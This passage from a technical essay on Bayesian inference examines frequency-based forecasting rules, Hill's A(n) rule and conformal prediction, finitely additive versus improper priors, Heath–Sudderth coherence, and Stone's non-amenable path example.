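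Under the observed-frequency rule, finite strings have two ranks, a higher one for constant strings and a lower one for all mixed strings. The measure for the lower rank is Haldane's improper prior. It gives the string heads, heads, tails the value ∫ θ dθ = 1/2. Adding another head gives ∫ θ² dθ = 1/3, so the forecast probability of that head is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. A constant string gets an infinite value, as the theorem requires. In the misreading limit there are infinitely many ranks, because each additional result in the minority lowers a string's rank.

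Armstrong and Sudderth also discuss *strict coherence*, which forbids giving away a ticket that might pay. This condition allows only one rank. On finite strings, Laplace's rule satisfies it but the observed-frequency rule does not. They find the condition too demanding in general, because it would rule out even countably additive priors on the unit interval.

### Following the frequency over a limited range

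Lad and Sanfilippo's beekeeper is more cautious. He adopts the sample proportion as his probability for the next hive only when 25 to 60 of his 100 hives have new queen cells. Otherwise he adjusts the proportion towards that range, keeping his probability within the limits of 0.10 and 0.70. Every record then has positive probability, so Bayes's formula supplies all the conditional probabilities he needs.

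His policy also commits him to using the sample proportion in smaller samples. With 99 hives he must use it for counts from 25 to 59, with 98 for counts from 25 to 58, and so on down to 65 hives, where he must use it only for a count of 25. If he also wants to use it when 40 of 101 hives have queen cells, then by exchangeability he must use it for every count from 25 to 61, which is a slightly wider range of proportions at both ends. If he continues in this way to 100,000 hives, he must use it for every count from 25 to 99,960. This is how his modest policy led to the adherent masses described earlier.

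Lad and Sanfilippo recommend starting from the large sample instead. If he adopts the policy for 25,000 to 60,000 hives out of 100,000, his forecasts after 100 hives almost equal the sample proportion when it is between about 0.34 and 0.51, and they stay between 0.25 and 0.60 whatever he finds. With two simple ways of adjusting forecasts outside the range, his prior tends to a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) between 0.25 and 0.60 and zero elsewhere. This is Haldane's prior without the two ends that made its area infinite.

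We can calculate how closely such a prior follows the frequency. If the interval runs from a to b, integration by parts gives

k/n − forecast = [bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ − aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / (nZ),

where Z is the integral of θᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from a to b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the right side is zero for every mixed record, which is the observed-frequency rule. For the beekeeper's interval, 40 hives out of 100 lead to a forecast of 0.4001, while 25 out of 100 lead to about 0.29. Anyone who likes to quote observed frequencies within a plausible range can therefore do so very nearly, with a countably additive prior that has a density.

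### Equal probabilities for the gaps

For measurements on a continuous scale, exact repeats are unlikely, so the proportion of past observations equal to a given value is a poor guide to the next one. Hill's A₍ₙ₎ rule, whose problems with conglomerability were mentioned earlier, uses the gaps between observations instead. If three measurements are 4.1, 4.7 and 5.2, the next one is equally likely to be below 4.1, between 4.1 and 4.7, between 4.7 and 5.2, or above 5.2, with probability 1/4 each. The rule does not specify how the probability is distributed within each interval.

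Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, traces the idea to R. A. Fisher, who credited it to "Student". Arthur Dempster stated it clearly in 1963 but thought that it "does not appear to have a Bayesian interpretation". In 1968 Hill tried to give it one, for people who know little about the shape of the distribution they are sampling from. Lane and Sudderth (1978), in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, report Hill's result that, for every n ≥ 1, no countably additive exchangeable law without ties satisfies the rule.

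The case n = 1 has a short proof. Whatever the first observation X₁ is, the rule gives probability 1/2 to X₂ being larger. For any number t, averaging over the values of X₁ above t gives

P(X₁ > t and X₂ > X₁) = ½ P(X₁ > t).

By exchangeability, the event "X₂ > t and X₁ > X₂" has the same probability. These are the only two ways for both observations to exceed t, so the probability that both do is P(X₁ > t). Hence, with probability 1, X₂ exceeds t whenever X₁ does, and vice versa. The probability that any given t separates the two observations is therefore zero. Any two different numbers have a rational number between them, and there are only countably many rationals, so by countable additivity the observations differ with probability zero. This contradicts the assumption of no ties. For larger n, the same argument works with the largest and second-largest of the n + 1 observations.

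Lane and Sudderth prove that finitely additive laws with the required properties exist for every n. An example for n = 1 is two measurements of an unknown length, with independent errors from the same continuous distribution and a finitely additive uniform prior that spreads the length over the whole line. The second measurement is equally likely to be above or below the first, whatever the first is. Any fixed number has probability zero of falling between them, because the length is almost certainly nowhere near it, yet the two measurements certainly differ. The conditional probability of 1/2 that the second is above the first is again primitive, since each value of the first measurement has probability zero.

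Sources disagree about what the rule becomes for coins. Polson and Zantedeschi identify it with the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which gives heads probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) after k heads in n tosses. The same formula comes from sorting the tosses, zeros (tails) before ones (heads), and counting the n + 1 gaps. Of these, k lie between or above the ones, n − k lie between or below the zeros, and the remaining gap is split equally between heads and tails. But Lad and Sanfilippo point out that A₍ₙ₎ does not allow ties, and coin tosses are almost all ties, so the formula is best seen as an analogue of Hill's rule. Its prior is countably additive, so Hill's impossibility result cannot apply to it.

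### Conformal prediction and the alleged Dutch book

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* extends the criticism of Hill's rule to *conformal prediction*, a popular way of adding error guarantees to the output of machine-learning models. The user chooses a score for how unusual an observation is. She ranks the score of each possible next value among the scores of the past observations and keeps the value unless its rank is among the most extreme. If the observations are exchangeable, the set she keeps contains the next observation with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. For example, if there are no ties, the next observation is below the largest of 19 earlier ones with probability 19/20.

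This guarantee holds before anyone sees the data. Hill's rule is stronger because it keeps the probability at 19/20 afterwards, whatever the 19 observations were. Suppose the observations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Before any are seen, the twentieth has probability 1/20 of exceeding all of the first 19. If the largest of those 19 is 0.999, the probability falls to 0.001. This is compatible with a conformal guarantee but not with A₍₁₉₎, under which the probability would still be 1/20.

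*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* considers treating the ranks as conditional probabilities at every sample size. The first of its three conclusions, that no countably additive exchangeable law has these conditional probabilities, is correct. But the paper describes the obstacle as arising only when the rule applies at all sample sizes together. Hill's result shows that no such law can satisfy the rule at even one sample size, including n = 1.

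Its second conclusion is that finitely additive versions fail conglomerability in some countable partition. The proof is a sketch and cites older work by Lane and Sudderth for the partition. Given the earlier result of Schervish and colleagues, such failures are typical of merely finitely additive probabilities and not peculiar to ranks.

The paper infers from this that the forecaster is open to a Dutch book. This wording conflicts with the coherence results for finitely additive probabilities. Heath and Sudderth, in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, prove that a decision-maker is coherent in de Finetti's sense exactly when some finitely additive prior yields her probabilities. Lane and Sudderth's finitely additive laws show that Hill's rule meets this condition, and Hill himself later called it "simple, coherent, and plausible". The alleged Dutch book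 needs infinitely many bets, which de Finetti's test does not allow. Polson and Zantedeschi cite a 1984 paper by Lane and Sudderth only for the finding that conglomerability can fail in nonparametric settings, which is a weaker claim than incoherence.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* acknowledges that a user of conformal prediction can accept all of these objections and keep her guarantee. The objections apply only if she treats the ranks as her probabilities after seeing the data.

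### The next toss and the next ten

Even where the data have positive probability, a forecast for the next toss does not determine the forecasts for longer runs, as the example of the two engineers showed. Suppose that, after seven heads in ten tosses, someone gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the eleventh. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that her probability of k more heads in a row could then be anything from 0.7ᵏ to 0.7. It is 0.7ᵏ if she is certain that θ is 0.7, and 0.7 if she thinks the remaining tosses will all be the same.

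The probability of two heads in two tosses is the posterior average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. Predicting three tosses also requires the average of θ³, and each further toss requires one more moment of the posterior. Treating the observed frequency as the known value of θ sets the variance to zero, and so understates the probability of long runs.

The observed-frequency rule itself gives a different answer if she applies it again after each imagined toss. Her probability of ten more heads is then

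7/10 · 8/11 · 9/12 · … · 16/19 = 0.087,

about three times the plug-in value of 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the difference is only 2 percent for a run of ten, but for a run of 100 the repeated rule gives about seven times the plug-in probability. More data therefore make plugging in safer for a run of fixed length, but not for runs of every length.

Polson and Zantedeschi direct their argument at *martingale posteriors*, which Fong, Holmes and Walker proposed in 2023 as an alternative to choosing a prior and a likelihood. The method's basic condition, that today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's, appeared earlier as a weaker substitute for exchangeability. This condition concerns only the average of θ, so it does not determine the probabilities of longer runs. Those are determined exactly when the forecaster specifies the whole distribution of the value her forecasts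 will approach. Many practical versions of the method do this.

Polson and Zantedeschi also claim that, under a proper scoring rule, plugging in does worse than the full Bayesian forecast of two or more tosses, whatever θ is. (A proper scoring rule gives the lowest expected penalty to someone who reports the true probabilities.) They show only that it does worse on average, by the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose she has a uniform prior and has seen no tosses. Plugging in 1/2 gives each of the four results of two tosses probability 1/4, while the full forecast gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed result. If the coin is fair, the plug-in probabilities are exactly right, so plugging in does no worse than the full forecast.

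## Improper priors read as finitely additive priors

For measurements with normally distributed errors, the full forecast does better than plugging in the estimate whatever the true value is, which was not true for the coin. The full forecast here comes from a prior whose total weight is infinite.

Suppose each measurement of an unknown quantity θ has a normal distribution around θ with variance 1. After n measurements with average x̄, the likelihood of θ is proportional to

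exp(−n(θ − x̄)²/2).

A forecaster who has no idea how large θ is might weight every value on the line equally. This *flat prior* is improper because its density is 1 everywhere, so the area under it is infinite. But multiplying the likelihood by this density leaves it unchanged, and the area under the likelihood, as a function of θ, is finite. Dividing by that area gives a normal posterior with mean x̄ and variance 1/n. The next measurement is θ plus a new error with variance 1, so its predictive distribution is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1 + 1/n.

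If four measurements average 10, the forecaster gives 95 percent probability to the next one lying between 7.81 and 12.19. Whatever θ is, the difference between the next measurement and x̄ has variance 1 + 1/n, so intervals computed this way contain the next measurement 95 percent of the time. Someone who plugs in 10 for θ gets the interval from 8.04 to 11.96, and intervals computed that way contain the next measurement only 92 percent of the time.

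The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast is also the same for every θ. It is ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for the flat prior and 1/(2n) for the plug-in forecast. With four measurements, these values are 0.112 and 0.125. *Optimality of the Right-Invariant Prior* (Bolik and Hofmann, 2024) proves, under weaker assumptions than earlier work, that priors of this type minimise the worst-case divergence among all prediction methods.

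### The same forecasts from a finitely additive prior

A finitely additive prior with total probability 1 can support these forecasts too. One such prior gives each set of values of θ the generalised limit, as N grows, of its probability under the uniform distribution on the interval from −N to N. Every bounded interval then has probability zero. Shifting a set by c changes the length of its part between −N and N by at most |c|, so its probability under the uniform distribution changes by at most |c|/(2N). This bound tends to zero as N grows, so shifting a set doesn't change its prior probability. I will call this the *shift-invariant prior*.

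Heath and Sudderth proved that the flat prior's posterior is also a posterior for the shift-invariant prior. For a single measurement x with error e, compare two ways of producing the pair (θ, x):

- draw θ uniformly between −N and N, and set x = θ + e;
- draw x uniformly between −N and N, and set θ = x − e.

For a given e, the two procedures differ only near the ends of the interval, so the averages of any function with values between −1 and 1 differ by at most |e|/N, which tends to zero as N grows. In the second procedure, θ given x is normal with mean x and variance 1, as under the flat prior.

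Under the second procedure, the forecaster's distribution for the first measurement, before she has any data, is the shift-invariant prior itself. She therefore gives probability zero to every bounded interval, including the one from −10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. Yet whatever she then observes, she predicts the second measurement to within a few units. With a coin, she could not find every possible result of the first toss as surprising as she finds any first measurement here, because at least one result must have positive probability.

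This leaves her a great deal of freedom. She could become certain that θ = 0 after any measurement between −10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, and her posteriors would still average to her prior, because she gives such measurements probability zero. The shift-invariant prior therefore permits the flat prior's forecasts but does not require them for any measurement she could realistically make. To get only those forecasts, she must also require that her forecasts shift by the same amount as the data.

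### Heath and Sudderth's game

Heath and Sudderth define coherence through a game with three players. A master of ceremonies picks θ, draws x from the distribution for that θ, and announces x. A bookmaker then posts odds on sets of values of θ. A gambler places finitely many bets, with bounded stakes that may depend on x. The bookmaker's odds are incoherent if some betting plan gives the gambler an expected profit above a fixed positive amount for every θ.

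The bookmaker's odds are a *posterior* of a prior π if every bounded function of θ and x has the same average whether we average first over x given θ and then over θ under π, or first over θ given x, using the odds, and then over x. This condition is disintegrability in the partition by the data. By the theorem, conditional probabilities for θ are coherent exactly when they are a posterior of some finitely additive prior.

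Let E(θ) be the gambler's expected profit at θ under some betting plan. If the odds come from a posterior of π, every bet is fair given x, so the average of E under π is zero. Therefore E cannot exceed a fixed positive amount at every θ.

For the other direction, suppose the odds are coherent. Any sum or multiple of betting plans is another plan, so the profit functions form a linear space. None of them can be below a fixed negative amount everywhere, because reversing the bets would then guarantee an expected profit. The space is therefore disjoint from the set of bounded functions with negative supremum. That set is convex and contains a small ball around the constant function −1, so a version of the Hahn–Banach theorem separates it from the space of profits. This gives a linear rule for averaging bounded functions that assigns average 0 to every profit function and a nonnegative average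 to every nonnegative function. Rescaled so that the constant 1 has average 1, the rule is a finitely additive prior, but the proof does not show that it is countably additive.

For forecasts, Eaton and Freedman show in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* that such a betting plan exists exactly when the forecasts are *strongly inconsistent*, a term introduced by the British statistician Mervyn Stone. Forecasts are strongly inconsistent if there are numbers α < β and a ticket, with a payoff that depends on the data and the next observation, that is worth at least β on average for every θ but that the forecaster values at no more than α after any data. The plug-in forecast is strongly inconsistent, because a ticket that pays 1 if the next measurement is more than 1.96 from the average of four is worth 0.08 for every θ, and the forecaster sells it for 0.05. Eaton and Sudderth (1999)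 prove in *Consistency and strong inconsistency of group-invariant predictive inferences* that, apart from the flat prior's forecast, every forecast that shifts by the same amount as the data is strongly inconsistent.

The gambler is guaranteed only an expected profit and may still lose in a particular case, so this test is stricter than de Finetti's, which is based on actual losses. But it is lenient in another way. A bookmaker passes even if he becomes certain that θ = 0 after any measurement below 10¹⁰⁰ in size, because the gambler can't expect a profit when θ is far larger than that.

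A coherent method can also perform worse than another method at every parameter value. When three or more unknown means θ are estimated together, the estimates under the flat prior are the observed values. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that another estimator has a lower expected squared error for every θ. The flat prior's estimates remain coherent because the improvement approaches zero as θ moves away from the point towards which Stein's estimator shrinks.

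Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) note in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* that the theorem concerns joint distributions that can be computed by averaging in either order, and that some finitely additive distributions cannot be computed this way.

### A flat prior that loses money

An improper prior can produce incoherent odds. In Heath and Sudderth's example, θ is positive and x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2. The likelihood of θ is 1/θ for θ between 2x/3 and 2x. Under a flat prior on the positive numbers, the posterior probability that θ is at most x is

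ln(3/2)/ln 3 = 0.37,

whatever x is. But for every θ, x is at least θ half the time. A gambler who always buys the ticket at 0.37 gains 0.13 on average for every θ.

In this problem, changing θ rescales the data instead of shifting them, so the natural improper prior is one that rescaling leaves unchanged, with density 1/θ. The posterior is then proportional to 1/θ² between 2x/3 and 2x, and the probability that θ is at most x is 1/2, as it should be.

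*Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors* (Berti and Rigo, 1994) studies finitely additive priors that give probability zero to every set with finite weight under an improper prior. It also characterises the inferences that are coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense. The shift-invariant prior is related to length on the whole line in this way, since it gives probability zero to every set of finite length. This relation does not identify the good improper priors, because it does not guarantee coherence. The limit of uniform priors from 0 to N has the same relation to the flat prior that was just shown to lead to losing bets.

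### Stone's paths

Matching the prior to the symmetry of the problem does not always help. Stone published an example in 1976, which *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* (Druilhet, 2017) describes. Someone rolls a four-sided die many times. Its faces are a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, where a and a⁻¹ undo each other, as do b and b⁻¹. Whenever a result undoes the one before it, the roller deletes both. The remaining string is a path θ, which the statistician does not see. After one more roll under the same rule, she sees the resulting path x and has to guess θ.

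Unless θ is empty, three of the four faces make the path longer and one makes it shorter. So for every θ, the last roll lengthened the path with probability at least 3/4. Suppose she gives every finite path equal weight. For any non-empty x, there are four possible paths θ, each with likelihood 1/4. One is x without its last symbol, and the other three are one symbol longer than x. Her posterior probability that the last roll lengthened the path is therefore 1/4. If a gambler buys a ticket from her at that price that pays 1 if the last roll lengthened the path, his expected gain is at least 1/2, whatever θ is.

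The flat prior gives the wrong odds because there are 4 × 3ˡ⁻¹ paths of length l. If x has length k, the prior gives paths of length k + 1 nine times as much total weight as paths of length k − 1. This turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of lengthening into odds of 3 to 1 against it.

Druilhet also considers the proper prior that is uniform over paths of length at most M. About two thirds of these paths have the full length M. The observed path x has length M or M + 1 with probability about 2/3, and then the last roll must have lengthened the path, because a longer θ is impossible. Otherwise the posterior probability is 1/4, except for the empty path. The average is

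2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 3/4,

so there is no inconsistency for any M. But for any fixed x, the posterior probability is 1/4 once M is large enough. The improper prior keeps this part of the answer and loses the paths at the edge, which always have two thirds of the probability.

On the line, the edge of the interval from −N to N becomes negligible as N grows. This fails for the paths because of the *group* they form, in which we combine two paths by writing one after the other and deleting what cancels. Suppose a finitely additive probability gave every set of paths the same value after we put a fixed symbol in front of each path in the set. Putting a in front of all the paths that start with a⁻¹ gives exactly the paths that do not start with a, so the probabilities of starting with a and with a⁻¹ would sum to 1. The same would hold for b and b⁻¹, so the four probabilities would sum to 2. But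 no path starts with two different symbols, so they can sum to at most 1, and no such finitely additive probability exists.

Groups that have an invariant finitely additive probability are called *amenable*. Shifts of the line and changes of scale form amenable groups. Heath and Sudderth's result about the shift-invariant prior extends to all amenable groups. Eaton and Sudderth prove that, under mild conditions, forecasts from the right-invariant prior are never strongly inconsistent if the group is amenable.

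Non-amenable groups also occur in ordinary statistics. Eaton and Freedman consider normal vectors with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, using an invariant improper prior that Harold Jeffreys recommended. With three observed vectors of two coordinates each, the probability is 0.18, for every covariance matrix, that the square of the next vector's first coordinate exceeds the sum of the squares of the three observed first coordinates. Jeffreys's prior gives this event a forecast probability of 0.29, whatever the data. Eaton and Sudderth find a coherent alternative by using a smaller, amenable group of matrices, but its forecasts for a coordinate depend on whether that coordinate is listed first or second. They show that every forecast invariant under the full group is strongly inconsistent.

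Druilhet instead gives every length equal weight and divides that weight equally among the paths of that length. The posterior probability of lengthening is then 3/4 for any x with at least two symbols. This prior is also improper, so he is right that an infinite total weight alone does not cause the paradox. However, the prior again lacks symmetry, because the weight of a path now depends on its distance from the empty path.

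### Priors without a posterior

Some finitely additive priors have no posterior. Lester Dubins showed this, and *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) later gave an example in which the distributions of the data are countably additive.

The half-adherent prior is another example when the observation is the toss on which the first head comes, which has a countably additive distribution for every positive θ. As in the first-head example, Bayes's formula gives the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … probability 0 whichever toss that is. These zeros cannot average to the forecaster's prior probability of 1/2 for the fractions, so no posterior exists. The odds she would post by Bayes's formula are still coherent. They are the odds from the uniform prior's posterior, and a gambler cannot exploit them even though they disagree with her own prior.

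*On the existence of inferences which are consistent with a given model* shows that every finitely additive prior has a matching inference if the distributions of the data are countably additive and every exact observation has probability zero for every θ. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to the date of the first head is enough to make it apply, even though the fraction carries no information about θ.

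*Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2016) uses a weaker standard of coherence that is closer to de Finetti's. Under this standard, a prior and a model can always be extended to a full set of conditional probabilities, usually in more than one way. The half-adherent forecaster can then keep both her prior and Bayes's formula, but her conditional probabilities still don't average to her unconditional ones.

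### Two limits of the same priors

The flat prior and the shift-invariant prior are both limits of uniform priors on longer and longer intervals, but they do not express the same opinion. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021) show in *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* that the two limits preserve different information.

We get the improper limit by multiplying each proper prior by a constant, here 2N, so that the weights of bounded intervals converge. The result is unique up to a constant factor and gives the relative weights of bounded regions. We get a finitely additive limit by keeping the total probability at 1 and taking generalised limits. Every bounded region then has probability zero, so the limit describes only how probability is divided among unbounded regions.

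One improper prior can correspond to many finitely additive ones. As N grows, the uniform priors from −N to N and from −N to 2N both converge to the flat prior after rescaling. In the finitely additive limit, the probability that θ is positive is 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second, though both limits are unchanged by shifts. Similarly, Haldane's prior for a coin is the rescaled limit of Beta priors as both parameters shrink to zero. The limiting probability of heads on the first toss depends on the ratio of the parameters and can be anything from 0 to 1.

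Conversely, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that if a sequence of proper priors gives every bounded region a probability tending to zero, we can modify it to converge to any improper prior we like without changing its finitely additive limits.

This affects forecasts. For example, the uniform prior from −N to N gives probability 1/√N to the part between −√N and √N. Suppose we keep that probability but redistribute it within this part, with density proportional to e^θ. Since 1/√N tends to 0 as N grows, every set has the same limiting probability as before. But the rescaled densities now tend to e^θ, and for any fixed measurement x, the posterior mean tends to x + 1 instead of x.

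A forecaster who used this new posterior for every x would be incoherent. For every θ, the measurement is at least θ with probability 1/2, but after any measurement she would give that event probability 0.16. Each modified proper prior avoids this problem because nearly all its probability lies beyond √N, where it centres the posterior near x for most measurements.

The paper concludes that a finitely additive prior of this kind is not the counterpart of any particular improper prior. The flat prior's forecasts therefore need their own justification. One option is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Armstrong and Sudderth do. The forecaster can then adopt the shift-invariant prior for unconditional probabilities and use length to compare bounded sets, so that θ is uniform between 0 and 10 given that it lies there. The forecasts after a measurement are then computed from length,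 and the finitely additive prior has no effect on them.

### Density without a finite total

The flat prior is countably additive and has a density relative to length, equal to 1 everywhere. It is improper only because that density does not integrate to 1. The shift-invariant prior has total probability 1, but it has no density because it is finitely and not countably additive.

The prior does satisfy the small-set condition, since every set of finite length has probability zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, that condition implied that a prior was countably additive and had a density. The proof relied on the interval's finite length, so it does not carry over to the whole line.

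A forecaster who insists on a density that integrates to 1 can truncate the flat prior at plus and minus one million. After four measurements averaging 10, her forecast is practically the same as it would be without truncation. Only 1 part in 100,000 of her prior probability is within ten units of the ends, where the cut-off could matter. In Stone's example, truncation matters however distant the cut-off is, because two thirds of the paths are always at the cut-off.
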